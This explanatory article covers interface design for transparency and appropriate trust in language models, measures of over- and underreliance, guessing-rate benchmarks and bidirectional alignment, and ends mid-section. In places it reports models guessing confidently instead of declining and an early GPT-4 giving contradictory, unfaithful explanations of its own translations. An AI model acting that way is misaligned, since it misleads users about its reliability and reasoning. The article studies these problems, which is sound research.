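# Designing language model interfaces for transparency and appropriate trust

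## What trust, reliance and transparency mean for language model answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting how a text will continue. People usually use these models through an interface, such as a chatbot, search engine, programming tool or office program. The interface includes the wording of the answer, the links beside it, the warning beneath it and anything else the product puts on the screen. Designing for transparency and appropriate trust means designing that interface so that people accept the model's good answers and catch its bad ones. The work draws on machine learning and on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and takes much of its vocabulary from older research on automation.

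In 2023, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that did not exist. A language model had generated the citations, and the lawyers did not know they were false. They could have accepted each citation, checked it by looking the case up, or rejected it and argued without it. Accepting took no effort at that moment and looked safe, since a false citation has the same form as a true one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) take the brief as evidence that even skilled professionals accept wrong output when it sounds plausible, especially if they lack the time to examine it.

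The same researchers analysed 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Three language models labelled each report for whether people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation, and a report counted only if all three agreed. The number of such incidents grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total. The database covers every kind of AI and includes only reported incidents, so it cannot be used to estimate how often language model users make this mistake.

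### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ is therefore a product:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

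The software may always pick the most probable token, or it may sample, drawing tokens at random so that more probable ones come up more often. Sampling is one reason the same question can get different answers.

The model first learns its probabilities from hundreds of billions of tokens of text or more. Its developers then adjust it, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people indicate which answers they prefer and the developers use those preferences as a reward signal. They may also connect the model to a search engine or other tools so that it can draw on documents as well as what it learned in training.

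No term in the product above represents truth, so a real case and an imaginary one can both be probable continuations of a legal argument. True statements are often probable because the training text contains many of them. But where that text has little on a subject, a model can still produce something that reads like an answer without having the correct content. Preference training only partly fixes this, because people can reward a correct answer over a polished wrong one only if they can tell them apart. Ibrahim and colleagues write that current models default to confident, fluent output and lack a reliable way to express uncertainty, and they warn that readers mistake the polish for reliability.

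The usual way of testing models may make this worse. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests which reward correct answers but don't penalise wrong ones give models, and the companies training them, an incentive to attempt every question. Multiple-choice exams without negative marking give students the same incentive.

Token probabilities are of limited use for warning users about wrong answers because they depend on how an answer is worded. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and a model assigns probability 0.4 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "It is Canberra", 0.2 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.1 to "Sydney". The three correct answers have a combined probability of 0.9, but none has more than 0.4 on its own. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) points out that a person who asks a chatbot a question presumably wants to know how likely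 the answer is to be correct, which may be quite different from how likely the model was to generate it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on automation separated trusting a machine from relying on it long before large language model chatbots existed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Lee and See (2004), a standard reference, and later work for the point that the relationship between the two is not linear. Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that the system will help them when they face uncertainty, while reliance is the behaviour of going along with the system's answer. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but so do wanting to save time or reduce workload and being curious about what the system can do. A lawyer with a midnight deadline may paste in a model's citation despite distrusting it. A doctor may think highly of a model and still look up every dose, because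 a mistake could kill someone. In both cases, answers to a questionnaire about trust would be a poor guide to what the person does.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is how much the system deserves trust on a particular kind of task, regardless of how much its users trust it.

Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts the model's answer where it is better than their own and rejects it otherwise. Overreliance is accepting advice that should have been rejected, and underreliance is the reverse. Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse in a 1997 typology of automation, and psychologists later used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to ignore accurate recommendations from a machine, for instance after seeing it err. The lawyers' brief is a case of overreliance. Underreliance is rarely reported because people who ignore a correct answer usually never learn what they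 missed.

Maximum trust is the wrong goal for an interface. Liao and Vaughan side with the more recent research position that transparency should raise trust where a system is trustworthy and lower it where it is not, whereas technology companies have often embraced transparency as a way to build trust. Simple arithmetic supports Liao and Vaughan's position. If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, a user who accepts every answer will also be right on 80, however much they know about the subject. A user who rejects every answer gets only their own score. To do better than both, the user has to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, and an interface that only makes people feel confident doesn't help them do that.

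The definition is hard to apply to language models because much of their output is partly right, and much of it concerns matters that have no agreed standard of correctness, such as career advice or the tone of a letter. It is also unclear what a person is trusting. It may be the underlying model, the application built on it, the company whose name is on the screen, or only one function of the product, and trust in one of these easily extends to the others. Liao and Vaughan treat both how to measure trustworthiness and what "appropriate" means as open questions.

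### A 2023 roadmap for transparency

Liao and Vaughan, both at Microsoft Research, set out a research programme in their August 2023 paper, a few months after the release of GPT-4. Its examples are now dated, but it is still a useful overview of the subject.

Transparency, on their account, means enabling people to form an appropriate understanding of what a system can do, where it fails, how it works and how to control its output. Which understanding is appropriate depends on who needs it and why. A programmer looking for the cause of a fault needs a mechanistic understanding, which means some idea of the parts and processes inside the model. A functional understanding would have been enough for the lawyers, who needed to know that the model sometimes cites cases that do not exist. Someone generating a funny birthday poem needs very little of either.

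Such understanding is hard to provide for language models, partly because they accept and return nearly any text. Earlier transparency research dealt mostly with specialised models, such as one that sorts loan applicants by risk, whose possible inputs and outputs anyone could list. Even a language model's makers cannot fully anticipate what it will do with a given input until they try it, and a small change of phrasing or an unannounced update can alter the result. As of 2023, no technique gave a complete picture of the knowledge in a large model or the reasoning behind its output. Outsiders often could not examine a model's internal parameters or the details of its training data because companies kept them private.

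Language model products add their own complications, and companies are in a hurry to release them. A search assistant may combine several models with a conventional search engine and filters, and a change to any component changes what the user sees. Users also vary widely. For a news article written with a model's help, Liao and Vaughan count both the writer and the reader as users of the output, and the people named in the article have an interest in it too. All of them bring a mental model, meaning their beliefs about what the system can do, how it works and when it fails. They form these beliefs from advertising, press coverage and the human sound of the prose, and tend to keep them even when the evidence contradicts them. Research on bidirectional human-AI alignment treats improving these beliefs as part of alignment.

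In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that two difficulties persist even as models become more capable: uncertainty about what a system can do and the complexity of its output. Designers had identified both before language models arrived.

Liao and Vaughan look to four existing approaches for remedies. The first is model reporting, in which a standard document, often called a model card, describes a model's intended uses, training data and test results, ideally with the results broken down by group or condition. Some of this information is hard to specify for a language model, including its inputs and outputs. Companies tend to offer sample prompts and responses instead, but hand-picked samples can mislead. Liao and Vaughan would rather let people try the model on their own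 material.

The next approach is to publish evaluation results, and they ask whom a test is for. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, may help researchers track progress but be too large for most other people to understand. A test of the underlying model may also provide little information about a search product whose developers have adapted that model and connected it to other software.

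Explanations are the third approach. Liao and Vaughan say an explanation should, at a minimum, be reasonably faithful to how the model works, understandable to its recipient and useful for what that person wants to do. Language models readily explain their answers, but those explanations can be unfaithful. In an example from Bubeck and colleagues that the paper reproduces, an early version of GPT-4 translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with a masculine noun and, when asked why, replied that the masculine is usually the default. It then listed "teacher" among the professions whose default form is feminine. In a fresh session, it translated "teacher" with a masculine noun and justified this by the same general rule. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but they contradict each other about "teacher", so they cannot both describe how the model chose.

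The last approach is to communicate uncertainty by telling the user how likely the answer is to be wrong. This works only if the estimate is calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers marked 70% certain are correct. The designer must then decide whether to show the estimate as a number, a word or a colour, and how precisely.

More information is not always better, though. In an earlier experiment by Vaughan and collaborators, people who could see the internals of a simple statistical model were less able to detect and correct its mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in. Liao and Vaughan also report the political objection that disclosure can shift responsibility from the company to the user. Small print saying that the model makes mistakes would have given the lawyers formal notice but would not have helped them identify which citations to check.

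### How often current models guess

How much trust a model deserves depends heavily on which model it is. One of the clearest comparisons comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis. Its current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, on subjects that include law, health, business and software engineering. The firm reports accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, and separately a "hallucination rate", which is really a rate of guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

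guessing rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions and declined or only partly answered the other half. It does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

In autumn 2026 the rates varied widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 nevertheless beats Astra on accuracy. Having broad knowledge and recognising its limits are separate abilities, and Jackson, Keating and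 colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience* from the start to distinguish them.

We can estimate the results for 100 of these questions from the published accuracy figures, guessing rates and net scores (correct answers minus incorrect ones).

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
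| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

One row does not add up to 100 because of rounding. Leaving partial answers aside, an answer from Opus 5.5 to a question of this difficulty has about a one in five chance of being wrong. For Argon the chance is about one in 25, but half the time Argon gives no full answer and the user has to look elsewhere. Fable is wrong more often than Argon but also right far more often. Which model serves a person better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how easily they can check it. A user who got used to one model would be badly prepared for another.

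A model's guessing rate can vary with its settings. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high, and many users will never look at this setting. The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a guessing rate of 15% for that model on the previous version of the test, which still contained questions that had become too easy, so figures from the two versions should not be compared. The test measures recall of difficult facts, and its rates do not carry over to tasks such as summarising a document the user has supplied.

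Companies' own figures need the same care. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, within hours, gave 2% instead. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 50%. A gap that wide suggests that OpenAI and Artificial Analysis were measuring different things under the same name. A designer who put either organization's figure in a product without saying what it is a percentage of would mislead users about how often to check the model's answers.

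## Define appropriate reliance and measure it

A designer can roughly estimate from a model's error rate how often users should reject its answers. Finding out whether they reject the incorrect ones requires an experiment and a definition of appropriate reliance specific enough to classify and count each decision. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and an interface can look better under one and worse under another.

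### The two-stage study

Most experimenters in this field use the judge-advisor system, a procedure from older psychological research on how people take advice from one another. The judge answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer and then answers again. When the advisor is a model, comparing the judge's two answers shows what the model's advice changed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) built a measure on this procedure in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and many later studies have adopted that measure.

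In their experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant read 16 reviews. For each one, they chose an answer and rated their confidence, then saw a computer's prediction and could keep or change their answer. A correct decision earned 12 cents. The predictor was a conventional text classifier, but the procedure works the same way with a language model. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, to get enough bad advice to study. People may behave differently when errors are as rare as in a real product.

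The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the first answer and the advice agree. A person has to choose between their own judgment and the model's only when the two differ. If someone answers "fake", sees the prediction "fake" and stays with "fake", nobody can tell whether they relied on the classifier or on themselves. If they switch to "genuine", they have abandoned both their own judgment and the advice, so it makes little sense to call that reliance on either.

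When a question has more than two options, the first answer and the advice can differ and both be wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) faced this problem in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, where they used the two-stage procedure to compare warnings and other changes to a language model's answers. One task used five-option reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They counted advice as bad whenever following it would not have improved on the person's first answer, so switching from one wrong option to another was overreliance. They dropped cases where the first answer matched the advice, which left 87.1% of the LSAT answers.

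### Two rates and a ratio

The two-stage procedure yields two rates. In both, "good advice" means advice that would have corrected a wrong first answer, and "bad advice" means advice that differed from the first answer but would not have improved on it.

relative reliance on the model = good advice adopted ÷ all good advice

relative self-reliance = bad advice rejected ÷ all bad advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Subtracting the first from 1 gives the underreliance rate, and subtracting the second from 1 gives the overreliance rate.

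In the hotel experiment, people who saw only the prediction adopted 30% of the good advice and rejected 72% of the bad. A second group also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced the classifier. They adopted 39% of the good advice, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and rejected 69% of the bad, which was not reliably different from the first group. The main fault in both groups was underreliance, which could not be inferred from their final accuracy of 54% and 56%, respectively.

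Bo and colleagues also combine the rates into one number:

appropriate reliance ratio = relative reliance on the model ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance)

The ratio is the rate at which people adopt good advice divided by the rate at which they adopt bad advice. At 1, they adopt both equally often, so their choices don't depend on whether the advice is right.

Ranking designs by a single number is convenient but can put them in the wrong order. Suppose users of three versions of an interface each face 100 two-option questions on which they disagree with the model, whose advice is good on 60 and bad on 40. Users decide correctly when they adopt good advice or reject bad advice.

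| Design | Good advice adopted (of 60) | Bad advice adopted (of 40) | Relative reliance on the model | Relative self-reliance | Ratio | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.875 | 69 |
| B | 36 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 66 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.975 | 4.0 | 45 |

Switching from design A to design B raises the ratio from 1.875 to 2.4 but lowers the number of right decisions from 69 to 66. Users of B reject six more pieces of bad advice than users of A, but also nine more pieces of good advice. Design C might be a warning so alarming that people ignore the model almost entirely. It has the best ratio of the three, yet its users would have got 60 questions right by accepting all of the model's advice.

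Ranking designs by the number of right decisions has two weaknesses. First, the number depends on the mix of advice. If 40 pieces had been good and 60 bad, and users had kept the same two rates, A would have produced 66 right decisions and B 69. Second, it treats every mistake as equally harmful. With the original mix, B misses nine more chances than A to correct an error but makes six fewer new errors, so B is the better design if adopting bad advice does more than one and a half times as much harm as ignoring good advice. That might well be true for a lawyer filing citations, but not for someone choosing a birthday poem.

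Schemmer and colleagues report the two rates as a pair for this reason. With the pair and the numbers of good and bad pieces of advice, readers can recalculate the result for their own product's error rate and their own view of which mistakes matter. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a case in which an overall score would have misled. Adding written explanations to a model's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. An overall score can rise this way whenever people accept more advice, good and bad, and most of it is good.

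Schemmer and colleagues apply a stricter standard, using the term "appropriate reliance" only when a person with advice does better than either the person or the model alone. In the example, the model alone would be right on 60 of the 100 disagreements and the person alone on 40, so A and B meet the standard and C does not. Participants in the hotel experiment did not meet it, because their accuracy with advice was not reliably different from their accuracy without it.

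Some tasks make this standard impossible to meet. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which have a pattern that people could learn to spot. If all of a model's errors were random and it was usually right when it disagreed with a user, the user's best strategy would be to accept every answer, which can only match the model's score. An interface could help the user beat that score only by supplying new information about which answers were wrong.

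### Relying too much and choosing badly

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by the outcome of each decision. If a model is right in 95 of every 100 disagreements with a user, and nothing on the screen distinguishes the other five, the user can do no better than to accept every answer. The usual definition would still record five cases of overreliance. Guo and colleagues also point to a related contradiction in published experiments. People assisted by a model did worse than the model alone, which suggests that they should have accepted its answers more often. But when the researchers sorted the mistakes by outcome, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have accepted the model's answers less often.

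Their remedy is to separate how often people accept the model's answer from which answers they accept. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the model's answer, given that it differs from their own. The appropriate level is the one an ideal decision-maker would reach with the same information. This ideal user knows how likely the model and the person each are to be right in a case of the kind on the screen, but does not know how the case will turn out. The calculation needs four scores:

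- R₀, the baseline, is the score from always following either the person or the model, whichever is better overall.
- R, the benchmark, is the ideal user's score when choosing case by case.
- Rᵐ is the ideal user's score when they must accept the model's answer exactly as often as the real users did.
- S is the real users' score.

The two kinds of loss are then

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

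discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − S) ÷ (R − R₀)

The denominator is the most anyone could gain by combining the user's judgment with the model's. Reliance loss is the share of that gain users lose by accepting the model's answers too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the share they lose by choosing the wrong answers to accept, given how often they accept. If the two add up to more than 1, users would have done better by always relying on their own judgment or always accepting the model's.

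For designs A and B, suppose half of the 100 disagreements concern old law and half concern recent law, and users can see which is which. The model is right on 45 of the 50 old-law questions but only 15 of the 50 recent ones. A user who always accepts the model's answer makes 60 right decisions, so R₀ is 60. The ideal user accepts every answer on old law and rejects every answer on recent law, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 right decisions. The possible gain is therefore 20, and the appropriate reliance level is 50%.

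Users of A accepted 61 answers. An ideal user who had to accept 61 would accept all 50 on old law and 11 on recent law. That user could expect 45 + (11 × 0.3) + (39 × 0.7) = 75.6 right decisions. Users of B accepted 46, and the same calculation gives 76.8.

| Design | Answers accepted | Best expected score at that rate (Rᵐ) | Actual score (S) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
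| A | 61 | 75.6 | 69 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| B | 46 | 76.8 | 66 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Users of B accept the model's answers almost as often as they should, but they accept many wrong ones. Urging them to trust the model a little more would recover at most about three right decisions. They would gain far more from learning that it is weak on recent law. Users of A lose 4.4 right decisions by accepting too often and another 6.6 by failing to tell right answers from wrong ones. B's users have the higher appropriate reliance ratio, but they may not be better judges of advice, because a high ratio is easier to reach when people accept less often.

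Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments, and in each case it changed or sharpened the original interpretation. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues had found that adding explanations did not improve people's performance on LSAT questions answered with a model's help. They suspected that the explanations made people rely on the model too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted the model's answers too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, so lowering users' general trust in the model would have addressed the smaller problem.

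In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from a model that was far better at the task than they were. Even the ideal user could do barely better than someone who always followed the model, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and the model together did better than the model alone. Calculating R and R₀ from pilot data would reveal such a problem before researchers recruit all the participants.

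The method assumes that the user picks either their own answer or the model's, but someone editing a letter can combine the two or write something else. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is a unique piece of text, because there are no repeated cases from which to calculate probabilities. Treating the recorded outcomes as the probabilities makes the ideal user look better informed than anyone could be. Guo and colleagues took that estimate as an upper bound and checked their conclusions by grouping similar cases. Discrimination loss also does not distinguish people who misjudge the model from people who misjudge themselves, although the two groups need different help.

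### Questionnaires and behaviour

Asking people whether they trust a system is much easier than recording hundreds of paired decisions. After the hotel task, Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.45 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them. The highlighting seems to have led people to adopt more good advice, an effect the researchers would have missed if they had used only the questionnaire.

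The ratings were somewhat related to behaviour. Participants who reported more trust followed more of the advice, both good and bad. A trust questionnaire may therefore help predict how much advice someone will take, but it is a poor test of whether an interface helps them take the right advice.

Trust ratings only loosely predict whether people follow a system's recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between that behaviour and scores on a scale of trust and intended reliance, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. People who used the system's explanations more tended to score higher, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to score lower. If that pattern is general, an interface that gets people to look at the evidence could receive lower trust ratings as a result.

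Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers measure all this. Their searches produced 729 results, and they kept the 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance through behaviour. Twenty of the 22 had participants answer before and after seeing the advice, and 20 also collected subjective ratings. The most common measures were these:

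| Measure | Studies (of 22) | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | Whether the advice changed anything |
| Overreliance | 13 | Good advice that people ignored |
| Relative reliance on the model | 10 | Bad advice that people adopted |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | Good advice that people ignored |
| Underreliance | 8 | Bad advice that people adopted |
| Share of decisions that agree with the model | 8 | Whether the advice was right |
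| Share of decisions switched to the model's answer | 8 | Whether the advice was right |

Thirteen studies measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance, so an interface that discouraged people from following good advice could have seemed successful in several of them.

Raees and Papangelis complain that researchers use "appropriate reliance" and "appropriate trust" interchangeably and often treat any adoption of advice as appropriate. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so their numbers cannot show how common this is across the field. The 22 studies they included are more careful, but even these measure different things. Ten use the definition from Schemmer and colleagues, ten use an older one that compares only the advice with the final decision, and two measure how strongly the system pulls people towards better or worse decisions.

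Measures with the same name can also have different denominators. The overreliance formula in the review's appendix divides the number of correct first answers that people abandoned by the total number of disagreements. For design A, this gives 16 out of 100, or 16%. Schemmer and colleagues' definition divides the same 16 by the 40 pieces of bad advice, which gives 40%. A reader who compared two papers without checking the formulas could mistake this for a large difference between the interfaces.

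The experiments in the review also differ from everyday chatbot use. Twenty of the 22 studied novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven only simulated the AI. In 45% of the studies, the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise. Raees and Papangelis note that most research covers tasks with a fixed correct answer and records one-off interactions.

A one-off measurement may mislead if people adjust to an assistant over time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, followed people through five conversations with a language model that argued for an answer to a reasoning question. For some participants the model had always been right, and for others always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without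 feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the model's record made no difference. A reliance rate from a study with feedback would therefore be a poor guide to a product whose users rarely learn when an answer was wrong.

### What one-stage studies and weight of advice miss

In a one-stage study, participants see the question and the model's answer together and respond once. This design is quicker to run and resembles how many people use chatbots, but it doesn't record what the person would have answered alone. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) set out the consequences for each of the eight combinations in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. The older definition counts a wrong answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake unaided. It also treats people as relying appropriately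 when they give a right answer after right advice, even if they already knew the answer and ignored the model.

How much a one-stage study overstates reliance depends on how hard the question is. Suppose 100 people see the same wrong answer and 60 of them submit it. If 35 of the 60 would have chosen it anyway, the advice misled 25 of the 65 people it could have misled, or 38%, but a one-stage study would measure 60%. Researchers can estimate the 35 from a control group that answers without advice, but they cannot use it to identify which individuals the advice misled.

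Asking participants for a first answer also changes the behaviour under study. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already worked through a question may cling to their own answer, which could explain why participants adopted so little of the good advice. Bo and colleagues wanted some of this effect, because they argue that crowd workers with nothing at stake accept advice too readily in one-stage studies. In their view, answering first puts these workers in the position of a student who tries a problem before consulting a chatbot. They also paid a bonus for each correct answer, both before and after the advice, and concede that some participants may have given two different answers to improve their chances of earning a bonus.

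Fogliato and colleagues compared the two procedures. Their participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and either saw the model's prediction from the start or made their own first. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, answering first reduced reliance loss and slightly increased discrimination loss. This means people accepted the model's prediction at closer to the ideal rate but were no better at choosing when to accept it. A two-stage study may therefore underestimate overreliance in a product that shows the model's answer immediately. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing first answers from people who did the task without advice, though they consider this an approximation too.

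For some requests, users have no answer of their own to record before they see the model's. A lawyer who asks a model for cases that support an argument may have none in mind, so researchers can instead observe whether the lawyer looks up the cases the model provides.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice, and researchers often measure how far they go:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

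Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first estimate toward the advice they receive. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, sees the advice 800 and settles on 600 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The formula doesn't include the true number, so the result is the same whether the jar holds 856 beans and the change improved the guess, or it holds 403 and the person gave up a nearly perfect one.

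The measure also becomes unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the denominator approaches zero. One participant in Bo and colleagues' bean-counting task first estimated 600, saw the advice of 544 and finished at 4,480, which gives a weight of advice of about −69. The researchers discarded these extreme values and treated estimates within about 10% of the advice as agreement.

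Classifying each of the remaining values as reliance or non-reliance requires a cut-off, and the choice greatly affects the results. When Bo and colleagues counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, people relied on it in 79.7% of trials. The figure fell to 60.7% when they required a move of more than half the distance, and to 32.7% when they required almost complete adoption. They calculated the two reliance rates at all three cut-offs so that readers could see which findings depended on the choice.

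## Bidirectional alignment and what users believe about the model

Reliance rates show which answers people accept, but a designer who wants to change those rates also needs to know what people believe about the model. A user may think that a chatbot looks up every fact, or that it must be able to do a simple sum because it has just explained a difficult theorem. Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, has mostly tried to correct the system and paid less attention to these beliefs. Bidirectional human-AI alignment is a research programme that treats the system's behaviour and users' beliefs about it as parts of one problem.

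### Alignment in two directions

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) proposed the framework in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a review of 411 papers from machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. They selected these from 34,213 publications dated January 2019 to January 2024 and sorted them by the questions they addressed. Much of this literature treated alignment as a one-way process, in which developers find out what people want and fit the system to it. Shen and colleagues object that people also change once they start using a system. For instance, writers who work with an AI assistant come to write differently and then need different things from the next assistant.

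Their definition therefore has two parts. Aligning AI to humans means using what people specify to train, steer and customise AI. Aligning humans to AI means studying how people's thinking and behaviour adapt, in order to help them understand AI, criticise it, work with it and adjust to it. "Humans" includes people who never use AI but feel its effects. Four research questions divide up the field:

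1. Which human values have researchers studied for alignment, and how do people specify them?
2. How can developers build those values into AI?
3. How might people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI?
4. How do people and society change their behaviour and react as AI advances?

Experiments on appropriate reliance come under question 3, along with explanations, audits, AI literacy courses and attempts to update users' mental models. The review found many studies that explained a system's individual decisions to people, but few that taught them the general skills needed to use and criticise AI. Most studies of collaboration also assumed that the AI was less capable than the person, which is no longer true for many tasks.

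Shen and colleagues chose values as the target of alignment, rather than instructions or preferences, partly because people can prefer things that harm them. This matters for interface design because a user may prefer a confident answer even when one that expresses doubt would serve them better.

The programme grew quickly in 2025. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025) organised *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, which received more than 100 submissions. A session at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, drew over 100 people. Later that year, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) published *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, in which they asked researchers to define "alignment" explicitly and identified long-term interaction and mutual understanding as gaps in the literature. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026)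 planned a second workshop, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, for CHI 2026 in Barcelona. In their proposal, they still listed how to measure bidirectional alignment as an open question.

### Who should adapt, and how anyone could tell

"Aligning humans to AI" can sound like asking users to make up for a faulty product. Suppose a company sells a legal assistant that cites real and invented cases with equal confidence, then offers lawyers a course on spotting the fakes. The lawyers now do work the company could have done, and if they miss an invented case, the company can blame them for ignoring their training. Liao and Vaughan reported the same worry about disclosure.

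Shen and colleagues can answer the charge that their framework requires people to submit to machines. Their definition includes criticising AI as well as adapting to it, and they call for audits of systems already in use and for interfaces that help people find a system's errors and intervene. They give equal weight to changing AI to suit people, so a lawyer's complaint about invented cases should lead to a better assistant. But the framework does not settle whether the user or the product should change when either could, and the company usually decides.

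In *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) place more of the responsibility on the product. They describe people who approach an assistant before they know quite what they want and receive a finished essay or plan anyway. Users are partly responsible because they overestimate the model's ability to guess their goals and underestimate the variety of help it could give. But Jo and colleagues also blame training that rewards carrying out instructions, and the single text box, which encourages one-shot requests. They propose that the system infer how far the user's thinking has got and leave the remaining decisions to the user. Teaching people to write better requests would be more burdensome, since specifying a task well takes considerable thought.

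The framework mainly organises research. It is a definition and a set of categories, so it makes no predictions that an experiment could disprove. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), a paper on refining a model's instructions, uses it as a heading for earlier studies of trust, explanations and mental models. This is useful if it leads people who train models to read research about users, but designers can't use the framework to decide which of two interfaces to build.

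*Co-Alignment* (2025) attempts a measurable version of bidirectional alignment, in which both partners adapt to each other during a task and a mathematical limit restricts how far their behaviour may shift. The paper reports that the partners worked together 46% better and were 23% more robust under unfamiliar conditions. However, the experiments used simulated people, and the partners communicated through a limited set of signals. The results show that two programs can adapt to each other this way, but not whether a person would benefit. The paper also raises the question of how far an AI system should be allowed to shape human thinking, which a technical limit cannot decide.

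A narrower, testable claim is that people make better decisions about a model when their beliefs about it become more accurate, even if the model stays the same. Testing it requires a way to measure how accurate those beliefs are.

### Model confidence and users' confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this distance in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year. Participants read a question with a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to participants. Both could also be checked against the correct answers.

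The main experiments had 301 participants, who each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. All three models are now old, so the effect sizes may not apply to current products.

Steyvers and colleagues used two measures. To calculate calibration error, they sorted the estimates into bands, such as 70% to 80%, and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct:

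calibration error = sum over bands of (share of all answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

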